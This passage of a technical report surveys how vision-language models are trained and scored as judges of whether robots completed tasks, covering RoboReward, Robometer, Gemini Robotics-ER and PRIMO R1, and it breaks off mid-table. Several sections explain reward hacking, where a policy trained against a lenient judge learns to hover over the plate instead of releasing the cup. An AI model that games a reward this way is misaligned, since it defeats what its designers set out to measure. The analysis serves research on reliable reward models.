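# Judging success and failure in open-ended robot tasks as a route to general task verification

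## What it means to judge whether a robot has done its task

Task verification in robotics means deciding whether a robot has done what someone asked of it. It matters most for robots that learn by trial and error, because they need to know which attempts worked in order to improve. For a game or a narrow control problem, an engineer can usually write the test by hand. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) point out in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* that this is difficult for most real-world tasks, partly because a camera image does not directly give the state of the scene and partly because it can be unclear what a successful state is. A household robot that follows instructions in ordinary language would also need a new test for nearly every instruction. Researchers have therefore turned to vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in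 text.

Take the instruction "put the red cup on the plate" and a table that holds a red cup, a blue cup, a plate and a glass of water. Four attempts might end like this:

- The red cup stands on the plate.
- The gripper is holding the red cup a few centimetres above the plate when the recording stops.
- The blue cup stands on the plate.
- The red cup stands on the plate, but the arm knocked over the glass on the way.

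Most people would pass the plain case of the red cup on the plate and fail the held cup and the blue cup. The spilled glass is harder to judge because the instruction does not mention it, so the wording alone does not determine whether the robot succeeded.

A case very similar to the held cup turned up in practice. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot with the task of moving a toy monkey on top of a yellow towel. The last frame shows the monkey in the air above the towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robots, gave the attempt 5 out of 5. The robot had made nearly all the right movements but had not put the monkey on the towel. A stricter definition of success would have ruled out this attempt. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, give one for a bowl, which must rest on the plate with the gripper open.

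In this report, a policy is the learned program that turns what a robot senses, and usually an instruction, into actions. An attempt is one run of a policy at a task, recorded from start to end (papers also say rollout, episode or trajectory). A judge is the person, code or neural network that decides how well the attempt went, and its decision is the verdict. Papers call the judge a verifier, a success detector, a reward model or a critic. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) defines it very generally as a mapping from a context (observations, a goal, perhaps an instruction) and a candidate behaviour to a score.

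That definition doesn't specify what the score means. Liang and colleagues reviewed 114 automated judges and sorted them by what they assess, such as whether the task is done, how far along it is, or which of two attempts is better. For the held cup, "no", "about 80 percent" and "better than the attempt that never touched the cup" could all be correct.

### What the verdict is for

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) lists four jobs that researchers now give to such judges, and a mistake has different consequences in each.

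The verdict can serve as a reward, the number a learning algorithm is designed to maximize. If the judge gives full reward while the robot is still holding the cup, letting go earns nothing more, and training may produce a policy that hovers without releasing it. Failing to reward a success also does harm, because it weakens the signal the robot learns from.

Judgments of success can also be used to filter training data. A laboratory with ten thousand recorded attempts might keep the ones judged successful and train the next policy to imitate them. If a failed attempt is wrongly judged a success, the policy is trained to imitate that failure too.

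Researchers also use these judgments to compare two versions of a policy, keeping the one that passes more often. A judge that errs equally often on both versions may still rank them correctly. But if one version tends to fail by hovering and the other by dropping the cup, a judge that too readily passes hovering attempts will favour the wrong one.

Finally, a robot can use a verdict during a task to decide whether to stop or try again. A wrong verdict at this stage can lead to a broken glass or a damaged arm.

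Wan and colleagues divide these uses by whether the attempts come from a search for high scores from the judge. Filtering a fixed set of recordings and comparing finished policies involve no such search, so good average accuracy is mostly enough. Using the judge's scores as a training reward does involve one, and Wan and colleagues put the stop-or-retry signal in the same group. In this group, one rare kind of failure that the judge passes may be enough to spoil the result. This is how reward hacking arises, in which a policy scores well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted the reward to measure.

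### Two places where reinforcement learning enters

Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards. An algorithm lets the model act, scores the result, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Reinforcement learning comes up in this subject in two places that are easy to confuse.

One use of the judge's verdict is to train the robot. The policy moves the arm, the judge assesses the recording, and the verdict becomes the reward. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), for example, the judge is a video-language model that writes out its reasoning at each time step and estimates how much of the task is complete. The robot learns tasks that are new to the judge, using only those estimates as its reward.

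The other is training the judge, which doesn't require a robot to move. The model receives recordings of past attempts, judges them, and earns a reward for each verdict that matches a stored answer. That answer can come from a simulator, which has the exact position of every object, or from people. Du and colleagues, who trained their judge by supervised learning, used human raters and settled disagreements by majority vote.

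While a judge is being trained, labels from outside the model correct its mistakes, but such labels are usually missing when a robot learns from the judge, so the judge's mistakes pass into the robot's behaviour. The terminology can obscure this difference, because papers on training a judge often call the judge itself the "policy", the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained.

A single training example for a judge looks roughly like the one below, which uses an invented scene. The images are arranged as in *From Passive Observer to Active Critic*, in which Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called PRIMO R1. The question is worded after Du and colleagues' template.

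| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Put the red cup on the plate. |
| Frames | A picture of the table before the robot moves; the video of the attempt; a picture of the last moment, with the red cup in the gripper above the plate |
| Question | Did the robot successfully put the red cup on the plate? |
| Answer on file, which the model does not receive | No |
| Reasoning that the model writes | The red cup has to rest on the plate. The gripper closes on the red cup, lifts it and carries it over the plate. In the last picture the fingers are still closed and there is a gap under the cup. The robot has not put it down. |
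| Verdict | No |
| Reward | 1, because the verdict matches the answer on file; "yes" would earn 0 |

The algorithm draws several such answers to the same question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

*Cosmos-Reason1* (NVIDIA, 2025) trained models on questions about the physical world, some of which asked whether a task was complete. A program compares the model's answer with the correct one as text, and a second, smaller check rewards the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. Neither check depends on what the reasoning says. A model that wrote "the cup is blue" and then correctly answered "no" would earn the same reward as one that reasoned well, and random guessing on an evenly split set of yes-or-no questions would earn the answer reward half the time. The training therefore depends heavily on how people prepare the questions.

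This works only because the researchers first turned open questions into multiple-choice ones. Descriptions of a physical scene lack the exact form that answers in mathematics and code have. People had to check the questions for ambiguity, pick incorrect options that were plausible but clearly wrong, and balance the options so that a model could not score better by favouring one letter. The mix of questions reflects this effort. Of the 30,304 questions, 1,092 concerned people, robots or vehicles carrying out tasks, while 24,079 came from puzzles that a program can generate, such as telling whether a video runs forward or backward.

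Liu and colleagues ask for a percentage instead of a yes or no, and their accuracy reward shrinks with the size of the error:

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{100}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the true progress and $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate. An estimate of 50 when the truth is 80 earns 0.7. In one example, a robot is folding a pair of shorts. PRIMO R1 writes a plan of five steps, finds the first two complete, notes that the top hem is still unfolded, and answers 50 percent. Liu and colleagues describe this figure as the share of planned steps that the model had confirmed, but two out of five is 40 percent. The written reasoning makes the verdict easier to inspect, but the reward does not depend on whether the verdict follows from that reasoning.

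### Why physical work is harder to check than a proof or a program

A computer can compare a numerical answer with the right one, or run a program against its tests, almost instantly and with very few resources. Wan and colleagues give four reasons why checking robot tasks is different.

In a simulator, a line of code can test whether the cup is touching the plate, because the simulator reports exact positions. On a real table, the judge has to work from camera images, which can mislead. In one *FailBench* attempt at putting food in a box, the gripper never closed. From one camera the grapes appear to be between its jaws, but two other cameras show them still lying on the table. The vision-language model under test received all three views and answered "success". Sometimes only a few dozen pixels show whether a peg is fully seated. Force sensors or sound might help, and four of the fourteen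 data sources in *FailBench* recorded one or the other, but the judges in its tests used only images and the instruction.

Each real trial takes time on a physical robot, and someone or something has to reset the scene afterwards. Navasardyan and colleagues note that researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials, too few to separate them with statistical confidence. If a policy's true success rate is 60 percent, its measured rate over 25 trials will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, so a policy with a true rate of 70 percent could easily score lower.

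A judge of a robot's task may have to give its verdict before the task ends, whereas a proof checker can wait for the last line. A single wrong movement may ruin the task or the hardware, and a judge that waits for the last frame can report that a glass fell over but cannot prevent it. A judge that acts early has less evidence, since a cup being carried to a plate looks much like one that the robot will never put down.

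Success also comes in degrees. The red cup might stand squarely on the plate, balance on the rim, or get there only after three clumsy tries. *RoboReward* grades attempts from 1 to 5 for this reason. *FailBench*, which uses yes-or-no labels, left out the clips with a grade of 4, along with attempts from another source that an operator had rated "suboptimal". This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it also removes some of the hardest cases, so a judge's accuracy on such a test is probably somewhat higher than it would be in use.

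### How to score a judge

Suppose a robot makes ten attempts at the red-cup task and two of them succeed. A judge gives each attempt a probability of success:

- successes: 0.9 and 0.6
- failures: 0.7, 0.55, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1

If any score above 0.5 counts as a "yes", the judge passes both successes and two failures. These two false positives are only a quarter of the failures, but if a laboratory used this judge to filter training data, they would make up half of the training set. Even a modest rate of false positives has this effect when successes are rare.

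The judge was right eight times out of ten, for a plain accuracy of 0.80. So is a judge that answers "no" to everything. Balanced accuracy tells them apart by averaging the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{successes judged correctly}}{\text{all successes}} + \frac{\text{failures judged correctly}}{\text{all failures}}\right)$$

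The first judge scores (2/2 + 6/8)/2, or about 0.88. The one that always answers "no" scores (0/2 + 8/8)/2 = 0.50, the same as guessing.

The difference has affected published results. RoboFAC-7B, a vision-language model further trained to detect robot failures, had a reported accuracy of 80.6 percent on a test set that was about four-fifths failures. Navasardyan and colleagues tested it on 30 failures and 30 successes. It labeled all the failures correctly but also labeled 28 of the successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 53 percent. When they reweighted these error rates to the original mix, plain accuracy was 81 percent, almost exactly the published figure.

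Both kinds of accuracy depend on the cut-off, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.50. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of a success and a failure. The judge scores the success higher in all of them except the pair with the success at 0.6 and the failure at 0.7, so its AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. AUROC is therefore a good measure for a judge that only has to rank attempts. It is less informative about a judge that has to decide when to stop. With the cut-off at 0.05, the judge in the example would pass all ten attempts and its AUROC would still be 0.94.

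### The competing views

Researchers disagree about what should do the judging. Some favor one general model that learns from large collections of labelled recordings, and some would also use reinforcement learning to teach that model to reason before it answers. Others would measure progress throughout the attempt instead of success at the end, write the test as code or formal logic, or keep human judges. Wan and colleagues, who surveyed about 150 judges, see a trade-off in this choice. When a verdict takes fewer resources and comes earlier and more often, a high score tends to prove less about the task.

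These views disagree on four questions. Can instructions and examples convey what counts as success, including what should happen to the glass that the instructions don't mention? Does skill at judging carry over to robots, tasks and camera angles that the judge has not seen? Does a judge remain accurate once a policy trains against it? And would a judge that mastered judging robot tasks be any closer to judging tasks in general?

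## The case for one general judge learned from labelled recordings

Supporters of a general judge think laboratories do not need to train a separate network for every instruction and camera position. A vision-language model has already learned from pictures and text what cups and plates look like and what "on" means. In their view, it still has to learn to judge whether an attempt worked, and it can learn this for many tasks at once from a large collection of labelled recordings.

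Judging also arguably carries over to new situations more easily than acting does. Du and colleagues point out that a policy has to learn how to do a task, down to the angle of the grip, while a judge only has to learn what the result should be. Two robots with very different arms can leave a cup in the same place, so one judge could serve both.

### Success as a question about a video

In March 2023 Du and colleagues applied this idea to Flamingo, a DeepMind vision-language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained it to answer a yes-or-no question about a short video, such as whether the robot had inserted the gear. Human raters had marked when each task succeeded. The researchers cut the recordings into clips of about seven seconds, kept eight frames of each, and labelled a clip "yes" if it ended with the task done. Training changed the layers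 that handle images but not the language layers.

An attempt usually spans several clips, so the verdicts on each clip have to be combined. An attempt at moving a gear counted as a success if the model answered "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last. In a simulated house, where a task might be to hit a candle with a pillow, a "yes" for any clip was enough, because such an action may leave no trace at the end.

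One of the three settings, the simulated house, supplied 546,887 training recordings of people and AI agents following instructions that other people had made up. The gear tasks used a real robot arm, with 101,789 demonstrations of inserting or removing a small, medium or large gear. The third setting was Ego4D, a collection of videos from cameras that people wore during activities such as washing dishes and gardening. For the house and the gears, Du and colleagues also had specialised judges, each of which engineers had designed for one setting only. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, shown for the gears as a range over the six tasks.

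| Test (March 2023) | Specialised judge | Flamingo-based judge |
|---|---|---|
| House: new recordings | 80.6 | 83.4 |
| House: new agents, familiar tasks | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| House: new agents, new tasks | 49.9 | 59.3 |
| Gears: usual camera | 97.3–99.1 | 82.1–96.0 |
| Gears: camera on the other side | 50.9–85.8 | 75.9–91.0 |
| Gears: extra objects in the basket | 71.8–93.8 | 82.4–96.1 |

Changes in appearance did the general model little harm. When the camera moved, the specialised judge for the large gear fell from 99.1 percent on insertion to roughly the level of guessing, while the Flamingo-based judge lost about five points. (The usual-camera row flatters both judges, because that test included the recordings they had trained on.)

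The model did worse on new tasks. Its score of 59.3 percent is better than guessing, but human raters reach about 88 percent on the same kind of recording. On Ego4D, it scored 99 percent on its training videos and 62 percent on new ones. Pretraining alone contributed almost nothing on this dataset. Flamingo scored 50 percent before any further training and 52 percent with four worked examples in its prompt. So in 2023, the model's general knowledge made a trained judge more robust, but it couldn't replace labels for the task at hand.

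The judge was still good enough to filter training data. Policies that imitated only the gear demonstrations it had passed succeeded in 55 to 75 percent of trials, with 20 trials per task. Du and colleagues also ran 100 harder trials of inserting the large gear, in which other gears might already be in place. The specialised judge was about four points more accurate on this task, but the choice of filter made little difference to the policy, which succeeded 30 percent of the time with the general judge and 33 percent with the specialised one.

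### Making failures out of successes

Du and colleagues used the same method to train a separate copy of Flamingo for each of three settings. In *RoboReward* (January 2026), a team from Stanford and UC Berkeley trained a single judge for many robots. Their training data came mainly from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. People had recorded these demonstrations to teach policies by example, so the recordings show successes. A judge trained only on these recordings could get every training example right by always answering "success".

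The team therefore made failures out of the successes, mainly by keeping the video and changing the instruction:

1. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, receives one frame per second of a successful attempt and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. From that description it plans four instructions that the same video would fail to satisfy, each closer to success than the one before.
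3. A small language model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, writes the instructions out, one for each grade from 1 to 4.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and grades against the video. If they don't fit, the process starts again.

One video shows a robot placing a pepper in a pot on a stove. The same video counts as partial progress for the instruction "place pepper in the shelf", since the robot did handle the pepper, but as no success for "clean the pot on the stove". Examples like these force the judge to use the instruction, because the video alone doesn't determine the grade.

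The team also kept the original instruction and cut the video short at an early, middle or late point. A cup still in the air when the video stops earns a lower grade than one on the plate. GPT-5 mini checked these grades too.

The grades describe the final state. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, and a 2 means a small but insufficient change. A 3 means good progress, but with a major requirement or several requirements unmet. A 4 means the object is in the right place and only one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means everything is in order. Letting go of the object counts as minor, so a red cup standing on the plate with the gripper still closed around it would get a 4. The prompt for planning new instructions also forbids phrases such as "release the gripper" for grades 2 to 4. Examples of a robot failing to let go therefore have to come from shortened videos or real failures.

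Failures made by editing data, called synthetic negatives, are weak examples because the robot in them is competent. If the instruction was changed, the robot is doing a different task, and if the video was shortened, the robot was interrupted. Natural failures came from RoboArena, a project in which people had rival policies attempt tasks on one type of arm and scored the results from 0 to 100. RoboArena supplied 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples, or about one in six.

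The team used these examples to train two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained the rest, roughly the reverse of what Du and colleagues had done with Flamingo. The model learns to predict the grade directly, without writing out any reasoning.

### How well the grades held up

For the benchmark, the team kept 2,831 attempts on 14 types of robot, with task descriptions that did not occur in the training set. A person looked at each one and discarded it if the grade seemed wrong. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's grade $\hat r_i$ and the correct grade $r_i$:

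$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i|$$

If all five grades were equally common, a judge that answered "3" every time would have an error of 1.2. These are some of the scores from January 2026, where lower is better. The overall score is an average over many data sources, of which RoboArena is one.

| Model | Overall | RoboArena only | Open X-Embodiment only |
|---|---|---|---|
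| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.683 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.801 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before this training | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.894 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.902 |

This result is encouraging for the general-judge view, because a fairly small open model trained on 45,000 examples beat every large commercial model in the comparison. However, its lead over GPT-5 mini is narrow. GPT-5 mini had also planned and checked the synthetic negatives, and the people who verified the test could see its reasoning as they decided, which may have helped it place second. RoboReward's first place may also be partly due to GPT-5 mini, since RoboReward was trained on grades that GPT-5 mini had approved.

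Training also helped much more on some attempts than on others. Compared with the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B, the error fell by about 26 percent on Open X-Embodiment, where the failures are synthetic, but by only 9 percent on RoboArena, where they are natural. The team's own experiment with the 4B model makes the contrast sharper:

| Training data | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboArena and unaltered successes | 1.450 | 0.797 |
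| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Synthetic negatives accounted for all of the overall improvement but did not improve results on RoboArena. The team's explanation is that the judge needs synthetic negatives to handle different types of arm, and RoboArena covers only one. That may be right, but the test failures outside RoboArena were generated the same way as the training failures, so some of the gain could come from the judge having learned to recognise failures made that way. Only testing on natural failures from many robots could separate the two explanations.

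The overall figure also averages over large differences between robots. On recordings of a two-armed robot unfolding a towel, RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394, which is worse than always answering "3" would give if the grades were evenly spread. On a set that includes making coffee and toast, its error was 0.890, compared with 0.495 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### From grades to robot behaviour

A low error on recordings is useful only if it leads to better policies. In simulation, more accurate grades went with better final policy performance, with a correlation of 0.83 across three tasks and several versions of the judge. Policies also learned faster from a judge trained to give grades than from one trained to answer yes or no, so the team chose grades.

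They then tried the 8B judge on a real arm in settings it had not trained on. The two tasks were moving the toy monkey onto the yellow towel and pulling out a drawer. The starting policy turned random noise into arm movements, and the reinforcement learning algorithm learned which noise led to high rewards. In one condition, a person supplied the reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In the others, the reward was a judge's grade at the end of each attempt. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

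| Source of the reward (January 2026) | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made some crude mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. RoboReward's advantage on the monkey task, ten successes against two, is hard to attribute to chance. Its shortfall against the human reward, two trials out of 20 on the drawer task and five on the monkey task, is less certain. The experiment shows that a general judge can replace a person in some robot training, but two short tasks are too few to show how often.

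### Learning from failures that nobody has graded

Robots fail often, so natural failures are easy to record, but grading them takes a lot of work. In a smooth demonstration, one can assume that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1. No such rule applies when the gripper lifts the red cup, drops it and then knocks it across the table, so people would have to grade that attempt frame by frame. Most earlier judges were trained without such recordings.

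*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses failed attempts by comparing them with successful ones. It is hard to say whether an attempt that dropped the cup made 20 or 40 percent progress, but easy to say that an attempt that put the cup on the plate was better. If someone has already marked one attempt as a success and another as a failure, the comparison needs no further human work.

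Their training set has 1,059,370 entries from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. Each entry pairs a video with a description, so one attempt filmed from two cameras can count twice, and the researchers cut 34,098 long recordings from one source into 216,911 entries. Only about 140,000 entries come from collections that mix good and bad attempts, and roughly 100,000 of those come from simulators. The remaining 38,000 or so show real robots succeeding and failing at comparable tasks, which is still a good deal more than RoboReward had.

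The judge, Robometer, starts from the same Qwen3-VL 4B model as the smaller RoboReward and has three outputs. For every frame it gives a progress score and a probability that the task is done, using only that frame and earlier ones. When it receives two videos, it also gives the probability that the first carries out the instruction better. Training minimizes the sum of three losses, which measure how wrong each output is:

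$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$$

The progress target for frame $t$ of a successful video with $T$ frames is $t/T$, so the second of eight frames should get 0.25. The success target is 0 until the task is finished and 1 from then on. For the comparison, let $q$ be the model's probability that the first video is better. The loss is

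$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \begin{cases} -\log q & \text{if the first video is better} \\ -\log(1-q) & \text{if the second video is better} \end{cases}$$

If the model predicts $q = 0.9$, its loss is about 0.1 when it is right and 2.3 when it is wrong. The model can still learn from a failure that has no progress label, because the comparison doesn't need one. All three outputs share the same underlying network, so learning to notice a dropped cup for the comparison can also improve the progress scores.

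Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues build the pairs in three ways. Some pairs contain two attempts at the same instruction, one better than the other. Others combine a video that matches the instruction with a video of a different task, whose target progress is 0 throughout. They make each remaining pair from a single successful attempt by playing part of it backwards, so that the cup returns to the table and the target progress falls. Every video in a pair has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

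Real recordings needed another correction because operators often keep filming after the task is over. The researchers watched ten recordings from each source to estimate when the task usually ends. If the end time varied too much within a source, they used that source only for comparisons.

### What the comparisons added

To test the result, the researchers collected new attempts at three universities, outside the training data of every judge in the comparison. One measure is the correlation between the progress score and time in successful videos. Another is Kendall's tau, which takes pairs of attempts at the same task and subtracts the share that the judge ranks in the wrong order from the share it ranks correctly. Random ranking gives about 0 and perfect ranking gives 1. The version of *ROBOMETER* that appeared at a robotics conference in July 2026 gives the same main results as the May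 version, from which these figures come:

| Training of Robometer (May 2026) | Correlation with time, successes only | Kendall's tau | Average final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column barely changes. A judge can follow a successful video almost perfectly and still give failures nearly the same final score, so tests that use only successes are weak evidence that it can detect failure. Comparisons fixed much of this problem, and natural and simulated failures helped further. Even so, an average gap of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 is modest for a judge whose scores will serve as rewards.

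On the same attempts, RoboReward 4B reached a tau of 0.50 and RoboReward 8B reached 0.47. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data and 0.64 when trained on its own. By this measure, Robometer's larger and more varied data set contributed more than its new training method.

One experiment offers evidence that pretraining matters. The researchers trained a network of about 500 million parameters on the full data set of a million entries. The network had no pretrained vision-language model at its core, though it received features from smaller pretrained image and text models. Its tau was 0.01. It was also about an eighth the size of the pretrained judge, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference, but the data were clearly not enough by themselves.

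There is also evidence for a more modest version of the view, in which laboratories start with the general judge and adapt it. On RoboFAC, a collection of about 11,000 robot successes and failures, Robometer had a tau of 0.44 without adaptation and 0.80 after further training on the collection. Qwen3-VL 4B reached only 0.10 after the same training.

### Robometer in robot training

For the robot trials, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues started from π0, a general policy from the company Physical Intelligence, and trained it with the noise-steering algorithm the RoboReward team had used. Robometer supplied the rewards and ended an attempt once its estimated probability of success passed 0.6, so people only had to reset the scene.

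The first task was to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a crowded table. Within 45 minutes of training, success rose from 20 to 85 percent with Robometer and to 55 percent with RoboReward 4B. The second task was to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. Success rose from 20 to 70 percent with Robometer but stayed at 20 percent with RoboReward. RoboReward did worse partly because it often gave full marks when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and rewarded the mistake.

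The design of these comparisons, again with 20 trials each, somewhat favours Robometer. RoboReward was trained to grade whole attempts from their final state, but here it was also used to decide during the attempt when to stop. The researchers used its 4B version, which had the better ranking score on their data, although the 8B version is much more accurate on RoboReward's own benchmark. The large improvement over the starting policy doesn't depend on which version they used.

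Robometer also improved policies trained only on recorded data. The researchers trained policies for an arm missing from Robometer's training set, using a fixed mixture of expert and sloppy demonstrations. With Robometer's rewards, the policies succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as with the best alternative. In another test, Robometer searched unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot for the 100 segments that best fitted an instruction. Policies that imitated those segments succeeded 4.5 times as often as policies trained on the best alternative selection. The alternatives also found many relevant segments, but more of them showed failed or clumsy attempts.

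Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge limits that more data of the same kind would not remove. A judge that works from a few frames can miss an important event early in a long task. It also receives no force data, so it can't detect a weak grip until the object slips.

### Google's embodied-reasoning models

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER models (ER stands for "embodied reasoning") plan tasks, read instruments and talk to people as well as judging success. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (April 2026) called success detection a cornerstone of autonomy. That version could combine views from several cameras, for instance to decide whether a blue pen was in its holder. Its single-camera and multi-camera scores come from different examples, so the difference between them doesn't measure the value of an extra camera.

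The next version came out on July 30, 2026, and Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, still presented it as the company's embodied-reasoning model at the start of December. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it detected success more accurately than the other models they compared, from both images and video. It now works from raw video instead of still pictures, which should help it catch spills and slips mid-task. A judge that receives only the final picture of the red cup on the plate might be unable to tell that the arm had knocked over the glass if the glass has rolled out of view.

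In Hansen and Xu's figures for two related skills, the model was much better at finding the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, than at judging how far along a task was. It scored 91.3 percent on the first, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. On the second, it placed 57.4 percent of video frames in the correct one of five bands of progress, where guessing would give about 20 percent if the bands were equally common.

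Google ran these tests itself, and they don't allow a direct comparison with RoboReward or Robometer. The January results for version 1.5 also don't apply to this model, which is two versions later and builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists success detection as an intended use but advises against relying on the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare or transport.

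## The case for teaching the judge to reason by reinforcement learning

RoboReward and Robometer produce a grade or a score without writing anything first. Liu and colleagues argue that models trained this way often give high progress scores to failed attempts because the movement looks like that of a successful one. For example, a video of a gripper that carries the red cup to the plate but never opens looks almost the same as a video of one that puts the cup down. A judge that has to write down what happened to the cup, and is rewarded only when its verdict is right, should learn to check whether the gripper let go.

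Written reasoning gives the model something to base its answer on. Once it has written that the cup must rest on the plate, it has a condition to look for in the last picture. But supervised training puts little weight on the answer when the reasoning is long, because the model learns to reproduce each example one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If an example has a hundred tokens of reasoning and one number at the end, the number accounts for about 1 percent of what the model is learning to reproduce. *SOLE-R1* gives this as its reason for adding reinforcement learning, which rewards the number itself. Reinforcement learning also needs only the correct answer to each question, so nobody has to write or mark the reasoning at that stage.

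### How group relative policy optimization works

PRIMO R1, SOLE-R1 and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1 all learned through the same algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A language model picks each token partly at random, so it can answer one question in several ways. GRPO draws a group of $G$ answers to the same question, computes a reward $r_i$ for each, and compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage:

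$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards in the group vary. An answer with a positive advantage earned a higher reward than the group average, and training makes the model more likely to produce it.

Suppose the recording stops with the red cup in the gripper above the plate, and the correct progress is 80 percent. The model gives four answers, and the reward is the one PRIMO R1 uses, which falls by 0.01 for each percentage point of error:

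| What the model writes | Estimate | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is over the plate, but the gripper has not opened. | 80 | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| The robot has lifted the cup and is still carrying it. | 70 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| The cup stands on the plate. | 100 | 0.8 | −0.45 |
| The robot has only just gripped the cup. | 50 | 0.7 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.112, so the advantage of the best answer is 0.15/0.112, or 1.34. That advantage applies to every token in the answer, including the reasoning, so a reward for the number can also change what the model writes before it. If descriptions of the gripper tend to come before accurate estimates, the model will describe the gripper more often.

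In this example, the reward also gives a higher score to the answer that wrongly declares the task finished than to the one that underestimates progress, because the first is off by 20 points and the second by 30. Someone who wants to catch unfinished tasks would probably consider the first mistake worse.

If all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. With GRPO, the model therefore learns only from questions where its answers earn different rewards.

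The advantages enter an objective that the algorithm tries to maximize:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, there is no extra benefit from making the best answer more than 1.2 times as likely as before, or the worst answer less than 0.8 times as likely. These limits keep one lucky group of answers from changing the model too much. The last term measures how far the model $\pi_\theta$ has drifted from a reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting.

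An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. This saves a lot of memory, which matters for models that already have to keep whole videos in memory.

### PRIMO R1 and the RoboFail questions

PRIMO R1 starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba. It receives the instruction, the video, and still images of the first and latest moments. Liu and colleagues added the stills because a model's internal representation of video captures movement but loses fine spatial detail, such as the gap under a cup. They prompt the model to plan the steps of the task, describe what it observes, and then reason about how much of the task the robot has completed.

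The training videos come from real AgiBot robots and from two simulators, BEHAVIOR-1K for long household tasks and RoboTwin for two-armed tasks. Timestamps divide each recording into subtasks, which provide the progress labels. In the first stage, the model imitated about 116,000 examples with written reasoning, some of them general questions about videos. In the second, it trained with GRPO on about 182,000 examples. The reward combined the accuracy of the estimate with a check of the answer's format.

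Liu and colleagues then compared the complete model with versions that skipped one or both stages. The first three columns below show mean relative accuracy, which measures how often an estimate falls within a series of error limits. In most of their comparisons, this score is close to 100 minus the average error in percentage points. The scores for familiar and new tasks are averages over the three training sources. The last column shows plain accuracy on RoboFail, a set of questions none of the versions had trained on.

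| Training (March 2026) | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New humanoid robot | RoboFail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 48.1 | 57.6 |
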